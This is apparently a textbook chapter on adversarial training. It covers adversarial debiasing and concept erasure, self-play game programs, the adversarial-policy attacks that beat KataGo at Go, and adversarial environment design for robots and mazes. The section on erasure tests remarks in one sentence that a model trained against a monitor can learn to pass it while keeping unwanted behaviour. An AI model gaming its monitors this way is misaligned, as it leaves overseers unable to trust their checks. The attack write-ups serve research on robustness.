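The second network can also predict a protected attribute, such as sex, instead of the dataset. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied this to a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting the "sex" column would not have been enough, because other columns also indicate a person's sex, such as "relationship", which includes the value "Wife".

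The goal was equality of odds, which means that among people in the same true income bracket, the model's predictions do not depend on sex. The adversary therefore receives the model's prediction and the true bracket, and learns to guess the person's sex. The prediction helps the adversary only if it contains information about sex that the true bracket does not.

Zhang and colleagues changed the update rule as well. Let g be the slope of the model's own loss with respect to its weights, and h the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The model moves against

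g − proj_h g − α · h

where proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h, and α does the job of λ. Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (1, 2) and h = (1, 0), and α is 0.5. Plain gradient reversal gives (0.5, 2), so the first weight falls, which lowers the adversary's loss and so helps the adversary. The extra term removes the 1 that g and h share, leaving (−0.5, 2). The first weight now rises, and the adversary's loss rises with it.

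Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for the two sexes became nearly equal. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners predicted to be high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be lower earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

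Much of this equality came from extra mistakes. The model missed more high-earning men, while high-earning women gained almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictions satisfy equality of odds if the best possible adversary does no better with them than without them. They also gave conditions under which training produces this result, but acknowledged that most neural networks do not meet those conditions. They called the training "hard to get right and often touchy".

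Researchers in this field often call the method "adversarial training", a phrase borrowed from GANs. The adversary only receives what the model computes, and the designer discards it after training. It cannot alter the model's inputs, and its loss does not depend on whether the model's answer is right. Because the model is never trained on inputs chosen to make it fail, there is no reason to expect it to resist adversarial examples.

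### Testing with a fresh classifier

When an adversary does no better than chance, the information may be gone, or the adversary may have failed to find it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested which was true, using tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into features. For the main task, a classifier used these features to predict either whether the tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. An adversary with gradient reversal learned to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same features. The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

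When the main task was predicting emojis and the attribute to hide was race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, measuring 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its features, with the same design and data as the adversary, and it was 56.0% accurate. On tweets not used in the earlier training, a new classifier was 59.7% accurate.

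The adversary's accuracy also ended near 50% in the other three settings. The table gives the accuracy of fresh classifiers on encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

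For gender, the adversary removed less than a fifth of the fresh classifier's advantage over guessing.

Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder did not fully hide the attribute even in its own training tweets. Fresh classifiers trained and tested on those tweets recovered it with 58% to 64% accuracy, so memorisation alone did not explain the leak. Rare words were part of the cause, perhaps because they appeared too seldom for training to remove what they revealed.

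The order of training probably matters too. While the encoder and adversary train together, the encoder changes at every step, so the adversary has to keep adapting and the encoder only has to defeat its current weights. The fresh classifier is trained afterwards, against an encoder that no longer changes, which puts it in the same position as anyone who later tries to extract the attribute.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once cut the accuracy of predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task at all. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped only in some settings, and restarting the adversary at intervals did not help. No method removed the attribute completely in every setting.

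Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that designers should check with a separately trained classifier. When an adversary fails to recover the hidden information, another classifier may still be able to. The separate check has the same limitation, since a better classifier might recover more. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor can learn to pass the monitor while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

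### Removal with a proof

Later methods are designed to prevent every classifier in a whole class from predicting the attribute. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses from the features, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. The paper proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average features. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the features. On a set of short biographies, removing gender this way lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

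The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a feature is always 0 for men and is 1 or −1 equally often for women. Its average is 0 for both groups, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from it, but a nonlinear classifier that uses the feature's absolute value can always tell the groups apart.

Protection against one nonlinear classifier may not extend to a similar one. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), a classifier of the type used for the removal recovered gender with 59% accuracy, but one of the same type with different settings reached 98%. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every nonlinear classifier is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because features could in principle carry an attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open. *Fundamental Limits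 of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that guarantees perfect removal, but only if the features take finitely many values and their distribution is known.

Two methods from 2026 come close to fully removing the hidden attribute in tests. One is Obliviator, which gradually lowers a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the features and the attribute are independent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that, on language models fine-tuned for the main task, the best earlier methods left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought several kinds of nonlinear classifier down to about chance, though performance on the main task fell somewhat.

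Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that loss of useful information in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train a second network to rebuild the original features from the cleaned ones plus the attribute. Because this network receives the attribute separately, the cleaned features do not need to contain it. On the biographies, with gender accuracy near chance at about 56%, their method kept 74% accuracy on profession, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the cleaned features are independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute from them and all other information survives. But the proof also assumes that the other information is independent of the attribute. Profession is not independent of gender, and training only approximates the other two conditions.

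A link like this between the task and the attribute also causes problems for linear removal. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays that a hospital might share as features so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The features should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Suppose a score is 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. The average score is then 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, and LEACE has to make the two averages equal. If it lowers every score with a tube by 0.77, then among images with the same diagnosis, a lower score reveals the tube.

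He and colleagues found this kind of leak in real X-ray features after LEACE, although a classifier given only the features did worse at detecting tubes than the diagnosis alone would. They also point out that chance-level performance by a linear classifier on the data used to fit LEACE is not evidence of safety, because the formula guarantees that result. Their alternative removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear detection of collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE, but the features still reveal whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

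## Go programs that learn by playing themselves

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against opponents that train alongside it. As in a GAN, the designer controls both sides. Self-play has produced programs that play chess and Go far better than any person. But these programs, like the encoders trained to hide facts about a tweet's author, can fail against an opponent they did not train with.

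### An opponent of the right strength

A player learns little from an opponent who always wins or always loses. A Go program that plays against a copy of itself always has an evenly matched opponent available, however weak or strong the program has become.

Samuel's 1959 checkers program could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula based on the number of pieces and other advantages. It then worked backwards through the possible moves, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This is a minimax problem in which the two players take turns.

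The program also saved positions from its games, along with the scores it had calculated for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position, the saved score already reflected the three moves after that, so the new calculation in effect reached six moves ahead. If the program saved the new score too, a later calculation could reach nine. Searching thus improved the saved scores, which made later searches more useful.

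*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing itself, starting from random weights. The network estimated the likely result from each position and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one. If White's estimated chance of winning rose from 60% to 70% after a move, training raised the 60% estimate a little and made smaller corrections to the estimates for earlier positions. At the end of the game, training used the actual result instead of a new estimate, so wins and losses gradually corrected the network's estimates.

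TD-Gammon's early backgammon games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play, because both sides moved at random. Yet after 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made TD-Gammon much stronger. In a 40-game test, a later version finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Robertie thought the program had found some strategies better than those of top human players. The dice, which chess and Go lack, probably helped by producing varied positions even when the program played only itself.

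### How AlphaZero's search and network improve each other

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

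Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations. Each one follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path. In the usual form of this search, the next move on a path is the one with the highest value of

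average value + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.05. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3. The formula gives about 0.17 for A and 0.32 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value. If B keeps doing badly, the search soon returns to A. When the search ends, the share of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's original probabilities because the search takes later moves into account.

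Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the actual result of the game and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first part pulls the network's estimate towards the result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those from the search. If 70% of the visits went to B, training raises B's probability from 0.3 towards 0.7. The next search then starts from better probabilities and spends more of its time on good moves, so it gives the network a better target. This is the same cycle as in Samuel's program, except that a network can also apply what it learned to positions it has never met.

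AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest, examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and its own predecessor at Go, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. DeepMind used the same general algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

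### Answering the latest opponent or the average one

AlphaZero always generated its training games with the latest network on both sides. AlphaGo Zero used the best network so far, and replaced it only when a new network won more than 55% of the games between them. Neither method includes a check that the new network still beats all the older ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, a player who always chooses the best answer to the latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the one before, so the player seems to improve every time.

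In 1951 the mathematician George Brown described a different rule, fictitious play, in which each player plays the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. If a program plays against its own history, starting with one round of rock, and repeats its last move whenever two replies are equally good, it plays paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and so on. The best reply still cycles, but each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the last. After 1,306 rounds, the history is 31% rock, 33% paper and 36% scissors. The best reply to that mixture is always to play rock, which wins only about 2% of the stake per round on average, compared with the whole stake against a player who always plays scissors.

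In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee requires an exact best response at every step and an accurate average of all earlier strategies, and training does not provide either in a game as large as Go.

A practical compromise is to keep a population of opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of many agents, so a new strategy had to work against more than the latest version of itself. This takes more computation than simple self-play, and there was a reason to think Go didn't need it. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued that cycles like rock-paper-scissors become rarer in real games as the players get stronger. If so, a program that beats professionals should almost never lose to a player whom beginners can beat.

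### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a player. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it searches per move, called "visits". Without search it plays like a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues estimate that above 128 visits it is better than any human.

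The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses.

The researchers trained the adversary in the style of AlphaZero, with two main changes. It played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. A player with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. The researchers moved on to later versions, and then gave KataGo more search, whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

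The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the adversary passed next, while it was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers had switched off KataGo's human-style features, and KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on. These facts count against some people's suggestion that it passed only out of politeness, as a human player might in a game that was clearly won. Modest amounts of search defeated this attack, and a ban on early passing stopped it completely.

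Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with the ban. The adversary learned a different strategy, which also worked without the ban. A player captures a connected group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save its stones at many points, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it does not. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

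The adversary using this cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays far above human level, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo (10% by a later estimate) and less than 2% as many games.

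The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. KataGo beats strong human players, those players would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, and it occurs well above the level of skill at which Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to fade.

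An attack found on one Go program can work on others, as with adversarial examples for image classifiers. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which even the best people almost never beat. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies. People can adapt better. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

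### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate gradually fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

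Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the win rate of a cyclic attacker trained against each program. The first row is the original attack.

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 65% | 27% |
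| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | – | 78% |

The first defence extends the developer's practice of training KataGo on positions from attacks. Besides being vulnerable to the cyclic attack, the December 2023 version had a new weakness, which an adversary exploited in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from taking a stone back. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the attack on the new weakness won none of 200 games, and the latest cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Training an older adversary further, with less than 1% as much computation as KataGo's own training, then produced the attacker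 in the third row.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary and kept beating the earlier ones, but the final adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

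They also trained two new attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. These took less than a tenth of the computation used to train the final KataGo, and won 81% and 91% of their games against it at 512 visits. Both attacks were again cyclic. When KataGo searched more, at 4,096 visits, the attackers won only 4% and 5% of their games.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo and the other programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their project website, *Adversarial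 policies in Go*, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained further against it, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% at a low level of search. Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause. However, the program had only a short training run, so this result is weaker evidence than the others of how much computation it would take to attack a fully trained one.

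### More training, or different opponents?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An opponent with the same habits rarely leads a program to explore unusual positions. If neither copy builds a small group in order to capture the ring of stones around it, neither learns to judge such rings, and many more games between them may not help. This would explain why further training has done so little to fix the problem. By May 2024, KataGo had received nearly twice as much training as the 2022 version, including on the added cyclic positions, yet the new adversary still won most of its games.

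Other self-taught Go programs have weaknesses too. According to Wang and colleagues, another team used a similar method to beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's losses among the known flaws of programs trained this way. Another is that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, sequences of repeated threats that beginners learn early.

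But some of the evidence suggests that KataGo just needs more training or more search. The original adversary's win rate drops as KataGo searches more. A search of 500,000 visits found a winning move in eight of ten positions where KataGo had made a decisive mistake against an earlier, weaker adversary. With unlimited search, a program would never make a mistake. Cyclic positions also made up only a tiny share of KataGo's training games, and attacks took more compute once it had trained on them. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

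More search alone looks unpromising as a defence. Wang and colleagues took five positions that KataGo had lost to the full-strength adversary and gave it a billion visits in each, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments, but it still chose a losing move every time. The adversary had apparently learned to set traps whose consequences lay further ahead than the search could reach. The weak results of the two new attackers at 4,096 visits do not prove safety either. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of computing time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the ninth-round adversary shows that such strategies exist against the same version of KataGo.

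More training seems likely to help only if it includes more varied opponents. People find the cyclic attacks so similar that anyone who can stop one can stop nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variant almost from scratch. Covering the variants one at a time is slow. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest using attacks that take less computation or a population of opponents, but they did not test either in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one approach that takes less computation, MADRID, which collects varied situations in which an agent plays badly without training an opponent to find them. Training methods designed to approach an equilibrium have beaten professional poker players and scaled to Stratego, a board game with far more possible lines of play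 than Go. It is not yet known whether they would remove the cyclic weakness.

The same kind of algorithm produced both KataGo and the adversary that beats it, and the two differ mainly in whom they trained against. KataGo trained against copies of itself and became better than any person, but it loses to an opponent that plays strangely. The adversary trained only against KataGo, so it beats KataGo but loses to beginners. Neither learned to play well against every opponent, as an equilibrium strategy would.

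The adversary also had an advantage because KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary looked for its faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could keep learning while attackers probe it, much as a spam filter's owner retrains the filter, though attackers could then adapt as spammers do.

For small parts of the game, programs can prove that a result holds against any attack, known or unknown. The 2025 study of life-and-death problems covers local fights in which one side tries to save a group and the other tries to capture it. Its solvers produce a tree of moves with a winning answer to every reply that matters, so even strange play cannot overturn the result. Like the certificates for image classifiers, such a proof covers only the cases it was made for, and a full game of Go is far too large to solve this way.

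## Simulated robots and maze solvers trained by an opponent that sets the difficulty

An opponent in Go can only make legal moves, but in a simulation, researchers can let the opponent push a robot or build the maze that the learner has to solve. The opponent then controls how hard the task is, and how this affects the learner depends on what the opponent is rewarded for.

### Pushing a robot off balance

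Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment the agent observes its state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action. The environment then returns a number called a reward, which might measure how far the robot has moved forward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

Training on real robots is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often train policies in simulation. But simulated physics never quite matches real physics, and a robot that walks well in the simulator may fall over on a more slippery floor. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated such mismatches as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. They trained a second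 agent to push the robot, hoping that a robot that could withstand well-aimed pushes would also cope with a different mass or floor.

Whenever the robot earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r, so the game is zero-sum. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the robot practises against it and learns to raise its own total reward.
2. The robot's policy stays fixed while the adversary practises and learns to lower that total.

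Most of the robots trained for 500 rounds. If the adversary never changed, a robot could learn to handle only that adversary's pushes.

The researchers decide where the adversary may push and how hard. In one task it pushes the foot of a one-legged hopper, and in another it pushes a pole that a moving cart has to balance. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the trained adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

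Pinto and colleagues compared their best RARL policies with the best from ordinary training, in the standard simulator with no adversary. A two-legged walker scored 5,854 with RARL and 5,418 with ordinary training, and a running robot called the half-cheetah scored 5,444 and 5,093. The hopper and a swimming robot did about 1% worse with RARL. When the team changed the robots' mass or the friction, RARL policies generally kept more of their reward than ordinary ones.

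Later tests were less favourable. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) varied three physical properties at once for each of five simulated robots. For the hopper, these were friction, which ranged from 0.1 to 3 times its standard value, and the masses of the torso and thigh. The table scales scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a newer method whose adversary chooses the physical properties directly, gets 1.

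| Training method | Worst combination of properties | Average over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Random properties in each practice run | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

RARL improved the robots' worst-case performance but made them worse on average. The hopper's average reward fell from 733 to 276. Domain randomisation, which uses random variation instead of an adversary, beat RARL on both measures. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the worst-case gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

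### Why one opponent may not be enough

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a weakness of training against a single adversary. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while an adversary supplies the wind. If the wind in a given place always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, just as a player in matching pennies can easily counter an opponent who always makes the same choice. The robot may then fall when the wind stops or changes direction. Random gusts don't solve the problem, because they cancel out on average and the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind.

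In one study, simulated robots trained against either one adversary or several, with a new one drawn at random for each practice run. Unlike RARL's adversary, these added their own commands to the robot's movements. The hopper, a one-legged robot, was then tested with its torso mass and friction changed by up to 30%. Its average reward was 1,182 when trained without an adversary, 1,094 when trained against a single adversary, and 2,039 when trained against three. Using more than three brought no further benefit.

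Hoppers trained against a single adversary scored well against that adversary but badly against adversaries from other training runs. KataGo has a similar weakness against opponents unlike itself. Hoppers trained against three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that RARL had done better with one adversary because its designers had carefully chosen which joints the adversary could push.

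Domain randomisation scored even higher on the hopper, at 2,662, but its policy had been trained on exactly the range of masses and frictions used in this test. On the half-cheetah it scored 3,864, well below the 5,659 of ordinary training, because the policy learned to handle low friction at the expense of other conditions. Domain randomisation therefore also needs a carefully chosen range.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods designed for robustness, including RARL, with six standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but by only 5.1 under the most severe.

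### A builder that makes impossible mazes

Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force because an adversary that is too strong can always stop the robot. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues showed this with a hopping robot whose joints the adversary could twist. Over the first 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's limit from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it. After that, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

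The problem gets worse when the adversary builds the whole environment. In unsupervised environment design, researchers specify what can vary, and a procedure chooses the details to suit the learner. In Dennis and colleagues' maze task, a network called the builder places the learner's starting point, then the goal, then blocks one at a time. The learner can see only the squares near it and gets a larger reward for reaching the goal sooner.

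If the builder's reward is the negative of the learner's, its best strategy is to wall off the goal. The learner then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better. Placing the blocks at random avoids this, but random blocks rarely form corridors or rooms, so the learner gets little practice with realistic mazes.

The fault is in the objective, so better training would not help. Suppose we judge each policy by its worst result over all possible mazes. If even one maze is impossible, every policy scores zero, and a policy that solves all the others ranks no higher than one that never moves.

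### Rewarding the builder for regret

Dennis and colleagues changed the builder's reward to the learner's regret, the gap between the best possible score on a maze and the learner's own. The best possible score is usually unknown, so they added a second solver on the builder's side and used its score instead. They called the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), with the learner as the protagonist and the second solver as the antagonist.

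Suppose the builder can choose among three mazes. The last three columns show what it would earn under different rules.

| Maze | Learner's score | Second solver's score | Reward for learner's failure | Reward for learner's success | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A maze builder rewarded when the learner fails picks an impossible maze, and one rewarded when the learner succeeds picks a maze the learner has already mastered. Only a builder rewarded for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score, picks a maze the learner can learn from.

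One round of PAIRED works as follows:

1. The builder lays out a maze.
2. The learner and the second solver each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second solver's best score minus the learner's average.
4. Training adjusts the learner to lower the regret, and the builder and second solver to raise it.

The learner can't affect the second solver's score, so it can lower regret only by solving mazes better.

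Rewarding the builder for regret also tends to make it favour mazes just beyond the learner's ability. Suppose the learner fails completely on two mazes, a short one on which the second solver scores 0.9 and a long one on which it scores 0.6. The builder earns more from the short maze. Once the learner can solve that maze, the regret on it shrinks and the builder earns more from the long one. In the experiments, PAIRED's mazes started with few blocks and short paths and gradually became more complex. The hostile builder's mazes did not lead the learner to longer paths in this way.

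The builder now acts something like a teacher, although its network and possible moves are the same as the hostile builder's. Dennis and colleagues made the hostile builder for comparison by removing the second solver from PAIRED and rewarding the builder for the learner's failure. The PAIRED builder is still an opponent, because the game between its team and the learner is zero-sum and its reward falls whenever the learner catches up. A GAN's discriminator also teaches its opponent, by passing it gradients, whereas the builder teaches only through its choice of mazes.

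Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium in which the builder and second solver could not do better against the learner even by changing their strategies together. An impossible maze no longer affects the comparison between policies, because every policy has zero regret on it. Their second result applies to tasks in which the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than any difference among successes or among failures. If some policy for such a task succeeds wherever success is possible, then every policy with the lowest worst-case regret does too. Neither result guarantees that training will reach such an equilibrium.

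They tested the learners on human-designed mazes that none of them had seen in training. Each percentage covers ten attempts by each of five trained learners.

| How the training mazes were made | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Builder rewarded for the learner's failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random blocks | 0% | 0% |

On easier tests with scattered blocks, learners trained on random mazes did about as well as those trained on PAIRED's mazes. On the harder tests, PAIRED's learners did clearly better but still failed most of the time.

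### When regret is hard to measure

The second solver's score does not show whether a maze can be solved if that solver has not learned to solve it either. A difficult but solvable maze on which both solvers score 0 looks the same as an impossible one, so the builder gets no reward for choosing it.

Many later methods use neither a second solver nor a trained builder. In Prioritised Level Replay, a program generates random environments, called levels, estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores those with high estimates for more practice. One common estimate compares the learner's highest score so far on a level with the score it now predicts. Another measures how far results exceed the learner's predictions. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can perform similarly to replay methods, but that it needs extra measures, such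 as bonuses that keep all the networks trying varied actions.

These estimates were unreliable. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked them on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, chosen to range from levels the learner always failed to levels it always solved. The estimates tended to follow the learner's success rate instead of its regret, so learners spent much of their practice on levels they had already mastered. One likely cause is that a robot predicts its own score badly when it sees only part of its surroundings. When several robots had to navigate at once, the leading methods did no better than training on random levels.

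Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, learnability. If the learner solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the learner always or never solves the level, 0.16 if it succeeds a fifth of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, if it succeeds half the time. With the usual settings, their method tests the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 training updates, half of the practice levels come from this set and half are new random ones. The method then selects a new set in the same way.

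This method beat both the replay methods and random levels in four test environments, although it has no adversary. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the same measure. But regret also worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it exactly, so the theory behind PAIRED may be sound despite flawed estimates of regret.

Selecting from random levels works only if some of them are useful, and in a large environment random generation may hardly ever produce a level that demands real skill. A builder could be trained to make such levels, but it typically gets a single reward after placing dozens of objects, which makes it hard to learn which placements mattered. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives the builder more frequent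 rewards and uses a new estimate of regret. The method consistently outperformed existing ones, especially in larger environments, so the case for random levels may hold mainly for small environments.

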